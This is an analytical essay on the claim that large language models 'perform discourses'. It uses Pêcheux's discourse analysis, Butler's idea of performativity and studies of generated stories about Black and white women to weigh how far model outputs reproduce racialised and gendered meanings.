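# Do Large Language Models Perform Discourses? The Argument that They Reproduce Racialised and Gendered Meanings

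## The claim and what would have to be true for it to hold

A large language model (LLM) is a program that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, and then usually tune to answer users. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. Some linguists and social theorists think the usual technical description of LLMs, as programs that process text, leaves out the most important part. Bonil, Hashiguti and colleagues (2025) write in *Yet another algorithmic bias* that LLMs "not only process language but also perform discourses", and so take part in producing racialised, gendered and hierarchical meanings. They are linguists and computer scientists at two Brazilian universities who work in the tradition of the French theorist Michel Pêcheux, for whom the meaning of a text depends on the social conditions that make it possible to say it.

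Two stories generated for the paper illustrate the claim. GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, wrote both in October 2024. Given the prompt "Write a short story about a Black woman", it produced an English story about Amara, whose grandmother has always told her that the family's roots go deep. Amara feels her grandmother's strength and speaks for the generations before her and the ones to come. When "white" replaced "Black" in the prompt, the model produced a story about Eliza, who leaves a chaotic city for a small town by the sea, looks at a piece of work that is imperfect but her own, and finds a new beginning.

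Neither story contains an insult, so a filter for abusive language would pass both, and Amara is an admirable character. The difference shows only when a reader compares them. Eliza may leave her past behind, while Amara has to carry hers and her ancestors' too. Bonil and colleagues grant that both portraits may fit the lives of real women. They object when these plots recur so regularly that they become the only positions from which a Black or a white woman can appear. Two stories can illustrate that objection but are too few to establish it.

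The claim does not depend on 2024 models. McKenna and Tshuma (2026), in *Insidious by Design*, gave ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot story openings in which only the character's name hinted at race. When "Nompilo Tshuma" got out of bed, the character lived in a poor area, supported by her family's sacrifices and hoping for something better. "Schalk" got out of bed with a plan, a bursary and an engineering society to join. The names differ in gender as well as race, and only one has a surname, so the comparison does not isolate race. By the study's count, there was also only one story for each combination of name, opening and model. McKenna and Tshuma call their findings suggestive, which seems right.

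### The terms

A discourse here means a socially and historically formed way of speaking about something. It makes some things easy to say and others hard. People who call immigrants "illegals" can move straight to policing, but need several sentences to get to why anyone migrated. They did not invent the term, and they may have no particular view on immigration.

Discourse analysts use "ideology" to mean the process that makes particular meanings look obvious, rather than a set of political opinions, as in everyday English. In this sense, a writer with no political opinions can still write an ideological sentence, and the best sign of ideology is that nobody notices anything unusual. One example is when a reader finds it unremarkable that Amara's strength comes from her ancestors and Eliza's from a change of scene.

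Meanings are racialised or gendered when they attach to people through social categories of race or gender that speakers treat as natural. Strength, which is not a racial trait, acquires a racialised meaning if stories keep including it, along with slavery and grandmothers, whenever the heroine is Black. The claim that these meanings are "hierarchical" needs a separate argument, because two groups can differ without one ranking above the other. Someone could reasonably prefer Amara's ties to Eliza's solitude, so the argument has to rest on the range of lives open to each character.

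### How an LLM comes to write a story

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of evidence for policymakers, describes the stages in which developers build these models. They first collect and clean text, much of it from the web. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, cites Dolma, a public training collection of three trillion tokens, about 85 per cent of it from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of web pages. A token is a chunk of text, often a whole word and sometimes part of one. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic usually keep the details of their commercial models' training collections private, so outsiders can rarely trace a plot to its source.

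Next, in pre-training, the program predicts a token, and when it is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the program's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its parts affect one another. After trillions of tokens, the weights capture statistical patterns in the collection. Barolo explains that patterns over-represented in the training data become over-represented in the output, while rare ones stay rare. If enough of the collected text links Black heroines to ancestors, words about one become more probable after words about the other, without a programmer having to write a rule that links them.

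Post-training then shapes how the model answers. Developers train it on chosen examples, reward outputs that people prefer and penalise those they don't. The judgements of paid raters and the policies of a company enter the model directly at this stage. Post-training matters a good deal for fiction. Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, dropped one model's version without post-training from their experiment because it could not produce coherent stories. Any story an ordinary user gets from a chatbot therefore reflects post-training as well as the collected text.

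The last step happens when a user types a prompt. The program gives every token in its vocabulary a score and converts the scores into probabilities. In the standard formula, the probability of token i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where z is a token's score and T is a setting called temperature. A low temperature favours the likeliest tokens and a high one gives unlikely tokens more of a chance, as *Entropy in Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Suppose a story has reached "She thought of her" and only three continuations are in the running: "grandmother", "boss" and "garden", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. At T = 0.5 "grandmother" rises to 87 per cent, and at T = 2 it falls to 51.

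The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and recalculates the probabilities for the next token. Each draw changes the odds for everything after it, so mentioning a grandmother in the first paragraph makes a family legacy more likely in the last. The word "Black" or "white" in the prompt also affects what follows, because the program computes every later probability from text that includes it.

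### Where the claim came from

The argument is older than chatbots. In 2011 the American information scholar Safiya Umoja Noble searched Google for "black girls", hoping to find activities for her stepdaughter and the girl's cousins, and got a page of pornography. A 2013 United Nations campaign treated Google's automatic search suggestions as evidence of what the public believes. Its posters printed them over the mouths of women of colour, including the suggestion that women should stay at home. In *Algorithms of Oppression*, Noble (2018) objected that the campaign blamed users and not the search engine. Users' clicks did affect the ranking, but so did paid placement and Google's own business interests. Much the same dispute now surrounds LLMs, except that the bias is attributed to the training text instead of to users.

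Benjamin (2019), in *Race after technology*, extended the point from search to software in general. Her term "the New Jim Code" covers new technologies that reproduce existing inequities while their promoters present them as more objective or progressive than the systems of an earlier era. Her first example is names. She argues that a name sets off a story about where a person comes from and where they should go. This nearly describes the Nompilo and Schalk experiment seven years later.

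In Brazil, the researcher Tarcízio Silva developed the idea as "algorithmic racism" in a 2022 book on which Bonil and colleagues draw directly. Tarcízio Silva defined the term again in an interview that Júlio Araújo, Kleber Silva and colleagues published in 2025 as *Racismo algorítmico, justiça epistêmica e reexistência digital*. He described it there as the way technologies, and the expectations around them, order social classification, resources and violence along racial lines in a world shaped by white supremacy. His leading example is facial recognition in public places. A short story, by contrast, does not flag anyone to the police or turn down anyone's loan, so anyone who calls it part of the same problem needs to explain how meanings do harm.

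Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, read 146 papers on "bias" and found that most did not say what they meant by the word. Researchers used "racial bias" both for programs that place African American names closer to unpleasant words and for filters that score tweets in African American English as more offensive. The first is an association with a group, while the second affects what happens to the group's own writing. Blodgett and colleagues separated allocational harms, where a system distributes jobs or credit unfairly, from representational harms, where it demeans a group or fails to recognise its existence. Thirty of the 146 papers gave allocational harm as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Blodgett and colleagues asked researchers to treat representational harm as harmful in its own right, and to say which system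 behaviours are harmful, how, to whom and why.

By that standard the discourse claim is fairly explicit. It holds that the models repeat a narrow set of plots, and that this harms the people the plots confine because readers take the narrow range as the truth. But the part about readers is a prediction, and no number of generated stories can confirm it.

### Four questions

The claim therefore has parts that can be true or false independently. The most basic is that LLM outputs carry patterned social meanings. Testing this takes many outputs, a comparison in which little besides race or gender changes, and a defensible interpretation of the difference. The evidence can come from summaries as well as fiction. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) compares people's life stories with LLM summaries of them, and reports that the summaries tended to present Black women at work and white women at leisure.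 Because the models were summarising existing stories, they had to select what to emphasise rather than invent a plot. However, the three models tested did not all shift the emphasis in the same way, and a claim about LLMs in general has to hold despite such differences.

For the claim to hold, the patterns must come from how developers made the model, not from the prompt or chance. Chance is easier to rule out. In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 continue a Kafka story 100 times from the moment when the narrator asks a policeman the way. Kafka's policeman tells him to give it up. In 50 of the 100 continuations the policeman told him to take the second left, and 16 mentioned a bakery. Thennal D K and Hatzel found similar repetition in ten newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. An automated judge compared a story with two others, one of them from the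 same source, and picked the one that resembled it more. For most of the larger models, the judge picked the same model's story more than 80 per cent of the time. When the first story was by a person, it picked the story by another person 31 per cent of the time. Changing the temperature made little difference.

Chance is therefore a poor explanation for a recurring plot. But the same results also make the discourse claim harder to support, because if nearly any prompt yields a stock plot, a stock plot about Black women is no evidence about race. For the claim to hold, the plot has to change in a consistent direction when the racial cue changes.

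The prompt is harder to rule out as the source. Someone who asks for a story about "a Black woman" has already made race relevant, and a human writer might well respond with a story about race. On this view, the user introduced the discourse and the model only continued it. Giving only a name in the prompt weakens this objection but does not remove it, because names also carry social information. The remedy depends on whether the pattern comes from the training text, the tuning or the user's wording.

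The claim also depends on readers, because Bonil and colleagues hold that meaning arises only when people read and interpret a text. Yet a typical user asks for and sees only one story, and Xu and colleagues point out that a single output can seem original to someone who has not read many like it. Amara's reader may therefore never meet the repetition that is supposed to cause harm. If repetition alone narrows what people imagine, that could protect her. It could also make her less likely to notice the pattern, while millions of other users receive much the same plot. Only studies of actual readers can show whether either happens.

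Whether "perform a discourse" describes an LLM better than "process text" is partly a conceptual question. A critic could accept every finding about patterns, origins and readers and still prefer "process text", on the grounds that a program that computes probabilities from skewed text needs no further description. Bonil and colleagues go some way towards this view later in the same paper, where they write that LLMs may "simulate discourse" but lack position and intention, and cannot produce meaning in the full sense. "Perform" must then refer to something that a program without intentions can do. The word is useful if it leads an analyst to expect things that "process text" would not, for instance that someone could delete every objectionable word from Amara's story without changing its meaning.

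## How discourse analysis separates a text from the conditions that produce it

Whether a story keeps its meaning when someone changes its words depends on where the meaning comes from. Michel Pêcheux (1938–1983), who studied philosophy in Paris in the early 1960s, thought linguists had avoided that question. Helsloot and Hak (2007) explain in *Pêcheux's Contribution to Discourse Analysis* that linguists had a science of language as a system but left the meaning of particular texts to everyday experience. Social scientists studied those texts through content analysis, sorting words or passages into categories and counting them. The General Inquirer, a system from 1966, did this with a dictionary that assigned words to categories in the researcher's theory. Pêcheux objected that someone still had to know what the words meant before counting them, and would bring their own ideology to the reading.

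He proposed instead to separate the textual surface from its conditions of production. The textual surface is what a text says, taken by itself. The conditions of production are the social and historical circumstances that determine what someone can say in the text and what it will mean. When an LLM produces the text, these conditions also include technical ones, such as the training data.

### "Freedom" in a classroom, a prison and a clinic

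*Language, Subject, Enunciation, Discourse* (2026), a Brazilian article on chatbots, retells an example from Pêcheux's first book, *Analyse automatique du discours* (1969). A philosophy professor speaks of freedom to students, a prison director to inmates while explaining the rules, and a therapist to a patient. If all three say, in the same words, that freedom means obeying a law one has given oneself, the students hear a thesis, which they may trace to Rousseau and dispute. The inmates hear that they should stop complaining about the rules, and the patient perhaps hears permission to stop living by a parent's rules.

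Pêcheux explained the difference in terms of positions. Each speaker assigns a place to themselves, to the listener and to the thing they are talking about. Helsloot and Hak stress that he called these places "imaginary" because they consist of images people hold, and that the images have material effects. People don't choose these images freely, because the images depend on relations such as boss and worker and on what others have said before. Meaning therefore stays fairly stable while the conditions do, and shifts when the same speaker addresses a different listener.

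Discourse analysis goes beyond the general point that context matters by claiming that a text gets its meaning from its relations to other texts. Pêcheux (1981), in *Analyse de discours et informatique*, described these as relations of equivalence, substitution and paraphrase between one textual surface and others. On this view, an analyst needs a set of texts that share the same conditions of production, and has to find out which expressions replace which, because a single text does not reveal those conditions.

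Pêcheux took the method from the American linguist Zellig Harris, who grouped expressions by the surroundings in which they occur. In Harris's standard example, an advertisement for a hair tonic, "millions" and "four out of five people in a nationwide survey" both come before "can't be wrong", so Harris put them in the same class without asking what either meant. Harris worked within one repetitive text, and Pêcheux extended the procedure to collections of texts.

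His program ran on a computer from 1971, but analysts first had to prepare the texts by hand. They assembled a set of texts, such as the motions that members put to the French Socialist Party's 1979 congress, broke each passage into elementary statements, and recorded how one statement depended on another. The computer then checked which words these linked pairs of statements shared in the same grammatical positions, and listed the pairs that were similar. It joined similar pairs into chains, so A and C could land in one group because both resembled B. Each group contained expressions that worked as synonyms or paraphrases in that set of texts. Finally, the program calculated which groups led to which, and so reconstructed small stretches of argument.

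By 1981 Pêcheux had turned against much of this. He found the hand-made grammatical analysis rigid and thought he had overrated how uniform a set of texts could be. He had also ignored questions, replies and interruptions. He now mocked the hope that a computer would work as a washing machine or X-ray device for texts. The summary of *Three stages of discourse analysis* (Pêcheux, 1995), published in English after his death, describes a path from "discursive machinery" to its deconstruction. This history matters for attempts to detect discourses in LLM output automatically, because the first person to try automatic detection gave up on the strong version of it.

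### What can and should be said

The theory that Bonil and colleagues use comes mostly from Pêcheux's second major book, *Language, Semantics and Ideology* (1982), first published in French in 1975. Its central concept is the discursive formation, which determines "what can and should be said" from a given position at a given moment. Pêcheux rejected the idea that each class has its own language. A union leaflet and a company report draw on the same grammar and vocabulary, but "strike" can be replaced by "defence of our jobs" in the leaflet and by "disruption" in the report.

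It follows that the same word can have different meanings in different formations, each equally obvious to the people who use it there, and that different words can have the same meaning within one formation. The second point matters more for LLMs because it predicts that replacing an offensive or worn expression with another from the same formation will often leave the meaning unchanged.

Pêcheux shared the term "discursive formation" with Michel Foucault, who had the same philosophical training. In *The Archaeology of Knowledge*, Foucault describes these formations by their objects, concepts and strategies, and by the positions from which people speak. In medicine, for example, a formation's rules determine what counts as a disease and who may diagnose one. Both theorists looked for the rules that make a statement possible and took little interest in what its author intended. But Pêcheux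 tied every formation to ideology and class struggle, whereas Foucault described the rules historically, without deriving them from class.

According to *Topicality of Michel Pêcheux*, the call for papers of an international conference on his work, other discourse analysts complained in the 1970s and 1980s that the concept of a discursive formation encouraged analysts to sort texts into types and risked circularity. An analyst who collects texts because they belong to a formation will find that formation in them. Researchers who generate stories about Black women and then find a discourse about Black women in them run the same risk. Comparing these stories with stories about white women, generated in the same way, partly protects against it.

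Pêcheux called the whole set of related discursive formations, some of which dominate others, the "interdiscourse". It always contains something already said "before, elsewhere and independently". People draw on this without noticing, because the meanings of words seem obvious within their own formation.

### What a sentence treats as settled

The conditions that produce a text leave traces in its grammar. Pêcheux began from an example by the logician Gottlob Frege: "He who discovered the elliptic form of the planetary orbits died in misery." Someone who says this asserts that Kepler died in misery and takes for granted that someone discovered the shape of the orbits. Anyone who denies the sentence ("he did not die in misery") still accepts the discovery. Frege attributed this to an imperfection of natural language that a well-made logical language would remove.

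Pêcheux gave the example of a sentence that an atheist might use: "He who saved the world by dying on the cross never existed." The main clause denies the existence of the person whom the opening clause treats as real. Pêcheux attributed this to two bodies of thought meeting in the sentence, not to a defect of grammar. A piece of Christian discourse appears inside the atheist's statement as if it were already there. Following his colleague Paul Henry, he called such content the preconstructed. He also concluded that ideological disputes do not come from sloppy language, because he thought it plainly wrong that clearer definitions would end them.

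Content from elsewhere can also take the form of an explanation. Someone who reports that a needle moved, "which shows that a current is passing", adds a link between needle and current that other people established. Pêcheux called this articulation, or the sustaining effect. The link in this example rests on science, but in ordinary talk it often rests on what "everyone knows", and it can turn a description into a demand. A soldier who hears "A French soldier does not retreat", which is worded as a description, learns that he must not retreat.

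### Speakers who take themselves for the source

Pêcheux denied that people stand outside the discursive formations and choose among them. He relied on his teacher, the Marxist philosopher Louis Althusser, who argued that "ideology interpellates individuals as subjects". To interpellate is to hail, as when a policeman calls "Hey, you there!" The person who responds has accepted that they are the one addressed, and has accepted a place in relation to the police. Althusser thought that families, schools and churches hail people in this way from the start, so nobody can remember a time before it. He compared two things that seem obvious, that I am myself and that words mean what they mean, and called both effects of ideology. Pêcheux said that linking the two defined all his work.

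Pêcheux then distinguished two "forgettings", neither of which means losing something once known. In forgetting 2, a speaker picks one wording and passes over others that the formation would have allowed. Speakers can be partly aware of this. They go back, rephrase and say "what I mean is", and the experience persuades them that they control their thought. In forgetting 1, speakers cannot see the formation that gave them the range of wordings, because they have no place outside it from which to look. They therefore take themselves to be the source of meanings that existed before them. He modelled this on Freud's account of repression, and said in the same book that his earlier use of Freud had made conscious thought look too independent.

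*Language, Subject, Enunciation, Discourse* suggests that an AI tool "reproduces this oblivion". The comparison is loose. An LLM does pass over other continuations, but its scoring of them involves no mistaken belief about where the words came from. If anyone forgets in a conversation with a chatbot, it is most likely the user, who may mistake a very common plot for an original one.

### Why the theory moved so easily to LLMs

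Harris's hypothesis is the most direct connection between Pêcheux and LLMs. LLMs represent words by embeddings, lists of numbers that a program learns from the contexts in which the words occur. *Topicality of Michel Pêcheux* points out that embeddings put Harris's hypothesis into practice, and that the 1969 program rested on a similar one. Older embeddings gave each word a single list, which blended the professor's "freedom" with the prison director's and the therapist's. The Transformer, the design behind current LLMs, recalculates the numbers for each passage, so "freedom" gets different numbers beside "parole" than beside "free will". This is something like a working counterpart to Pêcheux's thesis that a word changes meaning with its relations to other words.

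But the context of a word differs from its conditions of production. Pêcheux's analysts knew who had written their texts and separated those produced under different conditions. Developers of LLMs combine sermons, adverts and court records in one collection, and the model can use a speaker's position only so far as the text carries signs of it. If nothing in a text suggests that it was produced in a prison, the model cannot take that into account. The shared ancestry of discourse analysis and LLMs makes it plausible that LLMs pick up discursive patterns, but does not show that they do.

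Lakel (2025), in *From LLM to LDM*, draws a bolder conclusion from the same genealogy and proposes the name "Large Discourse Models". Lakel argues that a training collection is far more than strings of symbols, because millions of speakers in particular social positions left in it the genres, arguments and norms by which their societies work. This is a good reply to the claim that the collection contains only form. But Lakel goes too far in calling it a "structurally faithful" record of how a civilisation perceives reality. People who write little online, or whose writing the collectors filter out, are missing from it, and Lakel concedes that the models capture a population only as it has made itself available in a corpus.

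The theory also suits LLMs because it never relied on an author's intentions, which a critic cannot find in a generated story. Pêcheux had many followers in Brazil because the linguist Eni Orlandi and others had developed his work there since the 1980s. A Portuguese edition of his 1969 book came out five years before the English one.

*Language, Subject, Enunciation, Discourse*, the Brazilian article on chatbots, applies discourse analysis to one ChatGPT answer. The question was what it means to say that "o STF é podre" (Brazil's Supreme Court is rotten), a phrase from the part of the Brazilian right that wanted an amnesty for crimes around the 2022 election. ChatGPT listed several possible meanings, attributed them to "some people" and "certain groups", and closed by calling trust in the judiciary essential to democratic stability. The article concludes that ChatGPT inherits discursive positions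 from its training texts without being a subject. The reply does take a side, in a measured tone. But we can't tell from a single answer whether that side came from the training texts, because a company that tunes its chatbot to sound responsible would get much the same result.

Applying the theory to LLMs leaves out parts of it. Almeida Júnior's *Máquina de metassaberes* quotes a 1975 article in which Pêcheux and Catherine Fuchs built the theory from historical materialism, linguistics and a theory of discourse, with a psychoanalytic theory of the subject running through all three. An LLM has no unconscious in Freud's sense, and whether it can be a subject at all is a separate dispute. Class also becomes less prominent. Bonil and colleagues bring in race and gender from decolonial writers such as Frantz Fanon and Aníbal Quijano, who trace racial hierarchy to colonial rule. This extension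 is reasonable, but the 1975 book supports only part of their argument.

### Three senses of "perform"

Bonil and colleagues do not define "perform" where they introduce it, and the verb has at least three relevant meanings.

The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin, in lectures published in 1962, drew attention to utterances that perform the act they name. A registrar marries a couple by pronouncing them married, but only if there is an accepted procedure and the right person carries it out in the right circumstances. A guest who says the same words at the reception does not marry anyone. Austin later extended the point to speech in general, since stating and warning are also acts. A sentence about Amara's grandmother fits this account poorly, because it is neither a verdict nor a promise, and Austin deliberately set aside words spoken on stage or in a poem. Pêcheux also objected to the notion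 of a speech act. He thought it hides how discourse determines the speaker, because it makes taking a position look like something the speaker originates.

Judith Butler, the American philosopher, changed the idea in *Gender Trouble* (1990) and later work. For Butler, a midwife who announces "It's a girl" seems to report a fact but also begins a long series of acts, by the child and by others, that repeat what girls are supposed to be. In this view, gender results from the repetition, though it looks like the cause. No single act is enough to produce it, and nobody has to intend the outcome. Each act has force because it cites earlier ones. A category that depends on repetition can also change when people repeat it differently, and some critics of Pêcheux think his theory leaves too little room for this. *Topicality of Michel Pêcheux* mentions proposals to add Butler's concept of agency to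 his framework.

In the third sense, to perform is to play a part, as an actor plays Hamlet. A chatbot can do this by writing in the voice of a tax adviser. But this sense is too weak for the claim that language models perform discourses, because an actor can play a bigot without making the world more bigoted.

The claim that LLMs perform discourses needs Butler's sense of "perform", with one change. Butler wrote about people, who become gendered through what they do and are punished for doing it wrong. An LLM's outputs could help to sustain the public category, the stock of things that it seems natural to say about Black women, but generating Ana or Amara does not make the LLM a Black woman. The outputs can sustain that category only if they reach people who take up the repeated meanings, so a model that generated a million identical stories nobody read would perform nothing in this sense.

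### One sentence, read twice

In May 2024, Sabiá-2, a model from the Brazilian company Maritaca, generated one of the stories that Bonil and colleagues collected. The prompt, in Portuguese, was for a short story about a Black woman. In their translation, one sentence describes Ana as "known by everyone for her strength and determination", traits she inherited from her ancestors, who had met slavery and oppression with "indomitable courage".

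A reader who stays on the surface can find quite a lot:

- Ana is the topic, and she has two admirable traits.
- Everyone in her world agrees about them.
- The traits come from her ancestors. The Portuguese wording, "suas ancestrais", makes these ancestors women, which the English loses.
- The ancestors suffered slavery and were brave.
- The tone is warm, with no insult and no mention of race.

The last item is odd, since most readers will be sure that Ana is Black. They supply the word themselves from what they know of Brazilian history. Pêcheux's terms help explain how this happens. The enslaved ancestors are preconstructed, in that even someone who denied that Ana was known for her strength would still assume that her ancestors were enslaved. The phrase about inheritance is an articulation, like the remark about the needle and the current. It explains a woman's character by slavery, and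 the connection looks so natural that it needs no argument. If "slavery" were replaced with "hardship" and "indomitable" with "quiet", the phrase would still attribute Ana's character to what her people endured.

None of this shows where the connection came from. An analysis of the conditions of production has to ask about each of them:

| Condition | Questions about Ana's sentence |
|---|---|
| Corpus | Which Portuguese texts already explain a Black woman's character by slavery? Did novelists, teachers, activists or advertisers write them? How do the same texts explain a white woman's character? |
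| Tuning | Did raters or written rules favour uplifting heroines over dull or unpleasant ones? |
| Prompt | Does the sentence change if the user writes "preta" instead of "negra", gives only a name, or asks for a white woman? |
| Genre | Do short stories usually introduce a heroine by a virtue and its origin? |
| Reader | Who reads the sentence, and why? Does the reader notice having supplied the word "Black"? |

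The question about the prompt matters because its wording may influence the output. Portuguese has several words for Black people, and Bonil and colleagues kept "negra", which has been in wide use since the eighteenth century. They regard the English "black" as less tied to social and political movements than "negra". If they are right, the Portuguese prompt may by itself lead the model to use the language of those movements.

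The sentence's meaning can depend on the corpus it belongs to. In a memoir by a Black Brazilian woman who lost her family records to the slave trade, claiming enslaved women as a source of strength would challenge people who preferred to forget them. When a chatbot gives the same sentence to anyone who asks for a Black heroine, the sentence challenges no one and has become the expected thing to say. Pêcheux's theory predicts that the same words can differ in meaning this way. It also gives a reason not to treat every mention of ancestry as a stereotype.

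### The argument in premises

The claim that LLMs perform discourses can now be set out so that a critic knows where to attack it.

1. What a sentence means depends on the position from which people say or read it and on its relations to other sentences, as well as on its words.
2. The texts used to train LLMs carry the regular patterns of existing discourses, including some that attach meanings to people by race and gender.
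3. Training and tuning pass on some of these patterns, so that outputs change in a consistent direction when a character's race or gender changes.
4. The patterns leave some groups a narrower range of lives than others.
5. Readers take up these meanings, mostly without remarking on them, and the repetition helps to keep the categories in force. (This is the weakest premise.)

Therefore LLMs take part in producing racialised, gendered and hierarchical meanings, and in Butler's sense, as adapted above, they perform discourses.

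Philosophers of language will object to premise 1 if it means that words have no literal meaning, as Pêcheux believed. They can say that "freedom" means the same in the classroom and the prison, and that the inmates infer the rest of what is meant from who is speaking. The argument survives this objection because it requires only that people in different positions understand the same words differently, which both sides accept. Premises 2 to 4 can mostly be tested by measurement, but someone has to interpret the patterns before counting them, so Pêcheux's complaint about content analysis applies here too.

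Premise 5 is the weakest. It needs evidence from readers, and the theory makes that evidence hard to interpret. If readers notice nothing odd about Ana, a follower of Pêcheux can reply that ideology has made her look obvious, and if they do notice, that they have seen through the ideology. Either reply may be correct in a given case, but if the premise fits every reaction, no reaction supports it. It needs a prediction that could fail, such as that people who read many such stories will later imagine a narrower range of lives for Black women than people who read more varied ones. Without premise 5, the other premises support only the weaker conclusion that LLMs repeat racialised and gendered meanings which other people produced.

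## Whether a system with no speaker behind it can perform a discourse

At one point Bonil and colleagues come close to that weaker conclusion. When they introduce the claim that LLMs perform discourses, they justify it by saying that programming, like speaking or writing, carries ideology into what it produces. When they discuss their results, however, they hold that LLMs only simulate discourse and "cannot produce meaning in the full discursive sense". The models lack a position, an intention and what discourse theorists call alterity, a relation to someone else who may see things differently.

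Taken strictly, these passages conflict, because a program without a position can't help produce meaning if meaning depends on the position from which people speak. Bonil and colleagues trace the contrast between the stories to discursive formations that the models inherited from their training data. They argue that the link between "Black woman", "strength" and "resistance" is a statistical association inside the program, and that it evokes a particular history only when a person reads it. On this account, the people who wrote the training texts took positions, the program reproduces patterns from their writing, and readers turn those patterns back into meaning. The passages can be reconciled if "perform" describes this whole process and "simulate" describes the program's part in it.

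This works, but it concedes a lot, because a printing press also belongs to such a chain and nobody thinks that presses perform discourses. LLMs differ from presses because they compose text. No one had written Amara's story before GPT-4o generated it, and no person decided that she should have a grandmother. The chain has no speaker where a reader would normally find one. The remark about programming doesn't supply one, because the engineers who wrote the code for predicting tokens wrote nothing about heroines. The people who chose the training texts and rated the answers had more influence, but they didn't write the story either.

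### Form without meaning

The best-known argument for leaving the gap empty comes from the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They defined meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, the things that speakers want to get across:

M ⊆ E × I

Bender and Koller concluded that a program that learns only from text cannot learn which expressions go with which intents, because it encounters only the expressions. It might encounter the sentence "It's cold in here", for example, but never the speaker's wish that someone would close the window.

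They illustrated this with two English speakers on separate islands who exchange messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, then cuts one speaker off and answers in their place. The octopus handles small talk well. When the remaining islander describes a home-made coconut catapult, it can reply with a compliment, and the islander takes it as praise. But when a bear attacks and the islander asks what to do with a few sticks, the octopus cannot help because it has never come across a bear or a stick.

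The argument is most convincing about the compliment. People who send English sentences usually mean something by them, so the islander reads a meaning into the message. We can therefore explain why the islander feels understood without assuming that anyone understood. The idea got its slogan in 2021, when Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues called LLMs "stochastic parrots", programs that string words together by probability without reference to meaning.

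Bender and Koller's octopus example has held up poorly as a prediction, since current LLMs give usable advice on much harder practical problems than a bear attack. Lakel also cites Li and colleagues (2023), who trained a network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello and found that it had formed an internal record of the board. Text evidently contains more information about the world than the octopus could extract. Bender and Koller's point about intent still holds, but only because they define meaning to include intent. Lakel grants their whole argument but calls the result a tautology, since nobody had claimed that an artificial intelligence is a human one.

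The parrots argument also threatens the discourse claim less than its reputation suggests. The 2021 paper warned that LLMs would absorb the dominant views in their training text. *The rise of large language models* (Gillings, Kohn and Mautner, 2024) quotes a 2023 interview in which Bender said that white people, men and the wealthy are over-represented among the people who wrote this text. One can therefore deny that GPT-4o means anything by "grandmother" and still expect it to give Black heroines grandmothers. Gillings and colleagues take roughly this view. They agree with Bender and Koller about meaning but want discourse analysts to study LLM output as a type of discourse in its own right.

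### Positions without a subject

Some of Pêcheux's Brazilian followers do propose something in place of the missing speaker. *Language, Subject, Enunciation, Discourse* argues that the chatbot inherits positions but no subject holds them. The article is almost certainly by Silmara Dela da Silva, Ronaldo Freitas and Ceres Carneiro, whose talk of the same title is listed in the programme of the Paris conference *Actualité de Michel Pêcheux* (Université Paris-Est Créteil and Université Paris-Nanterre, 2025).

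The argument begins with Pêcheux's view that meaning depends on the relation between language and the places that people occupy. It adds that chatbots produce meaning by manipulating language, and concludes that such places must play some part in a chatbot's text, or the text would have no meaning. Bender and Koller would reject the claim that chatbots produce meaning. A text can make sense to its reader even if whatever composed it meant nothing by it, as the octopus's compliment did. The case that chatbots perform discourses therefore has to rest on what ChatGPT wrote.

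To get an answer on a disputed subject, the researchers started from "sem anistia" (no amnesty), a slogan of the Brazilian left. They reversed it, searched online for what amnesty supporters were saying, and found the phrase about the rotten Supreme Court. They then asked ChatGPT what it means to say this, a question that invites explanation rather than agreement. The reply covered accusations of corruption, bias and illegitimacy, then the phrase's use as rhetoric and the consequences of saying it.

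ChatGPT's reply discussed consequences, which nobody had asked about, and there it described a division between people who defend democratic institutions and people who criticise them. This wording places anyone who calls the court rotten opposite the defenders of democracy, and leaves no room for someone who attacks the court because they think it undemocratic. The researchers are right that the position lies more in how the sentence divides people than in any opinion it states. Elsewhere in the reply, though, ChatGPT called criticism of the court legitimate in a democracy.

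A single answer can't support a much stronger conclusion than that. The article doesn't identify the version of ChatGPT or report any repetitions, so another attempt might have produced a different division. The researchers also didn't ask the opposite question, what it means to say "no amnesty". If ChatGPT had warned about the consequences of that slogan too, the warning would look like a general response to political slogans. The researchers themselves list programming and "rules of value", along with the training data, as sources of the position.

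Another article from the same school, *GenAI-Generated Authorship*, argues nearly the opposite, using Eni Orlandi's concept of "metallic memory". When people write, they draw on what others have said before and forget that they are doing so. A machine's memory, in this view, only accumulates what people have said, replacing history with quantity, until everything becomes ideologically equivalent information. Such a system could not inherit a position, because it would have made all positions equivalent.

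The reply about the court partly fits this description, since it sets one accusation beside another in a numbered list. But the items are not equivalent, because ChatGPT attributed the accusations to "groups" and stated the importance of trusting the judiciary without attributing it to anybody. Orlandi's metaphor better describes the loss of sources, which Gillings and colleagues illustrate by comparing a labelled storage cupboard with a food blender. Differences between positions can survive as differences in wording, even when nobody can recover who held them.

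Having a position in a text does not make something a subject. D'Amato (2024), in *ChatGPT*, draws on Foucault's idea that power shapes subjects, who can also work on themselves and change how they behave. D'Amato finds that the systems of the time could not do this and would need a body to look after and act with, imagination, and the ability to reflect on their own conduct. This agrees with the Brazilian article but leaves open whether a discourse needs a subject.

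### Large Discourse Models

Lakel thinks the parrots argument misdescribes the training text. Every document, Lakel argues, contains traces of three kinds of regularity. For example, a station announcer might say, "I'm sorry to say that the 8.15 is late again."

- Some regularities belong to the world that people perceive and act in. The 8.15 is a particular train, and "again" refers to earlier mornings.
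- Others belong to embodied thought. "I'm sorry to say" conveys the speaker's attitude to the news.
- The rest belong to discourse. Station announcements are a genre with a customary tone, an audience of passengers, and limits on what staff may say about the railway.

An LLM has no lived experience. It operates only on the regularities of discourse, and has access to the world and human thought only through documents. Lakel therefore sets aside whether the models understand and asks whose positions they reproduce and whose they suppress. The main attraction of the proposal is that researchers can pursue that question without a theory of understanding. The main difficulty is that Lakel assumes the answer by using the name "Large Discourse Model", and reports no experiments to support it.

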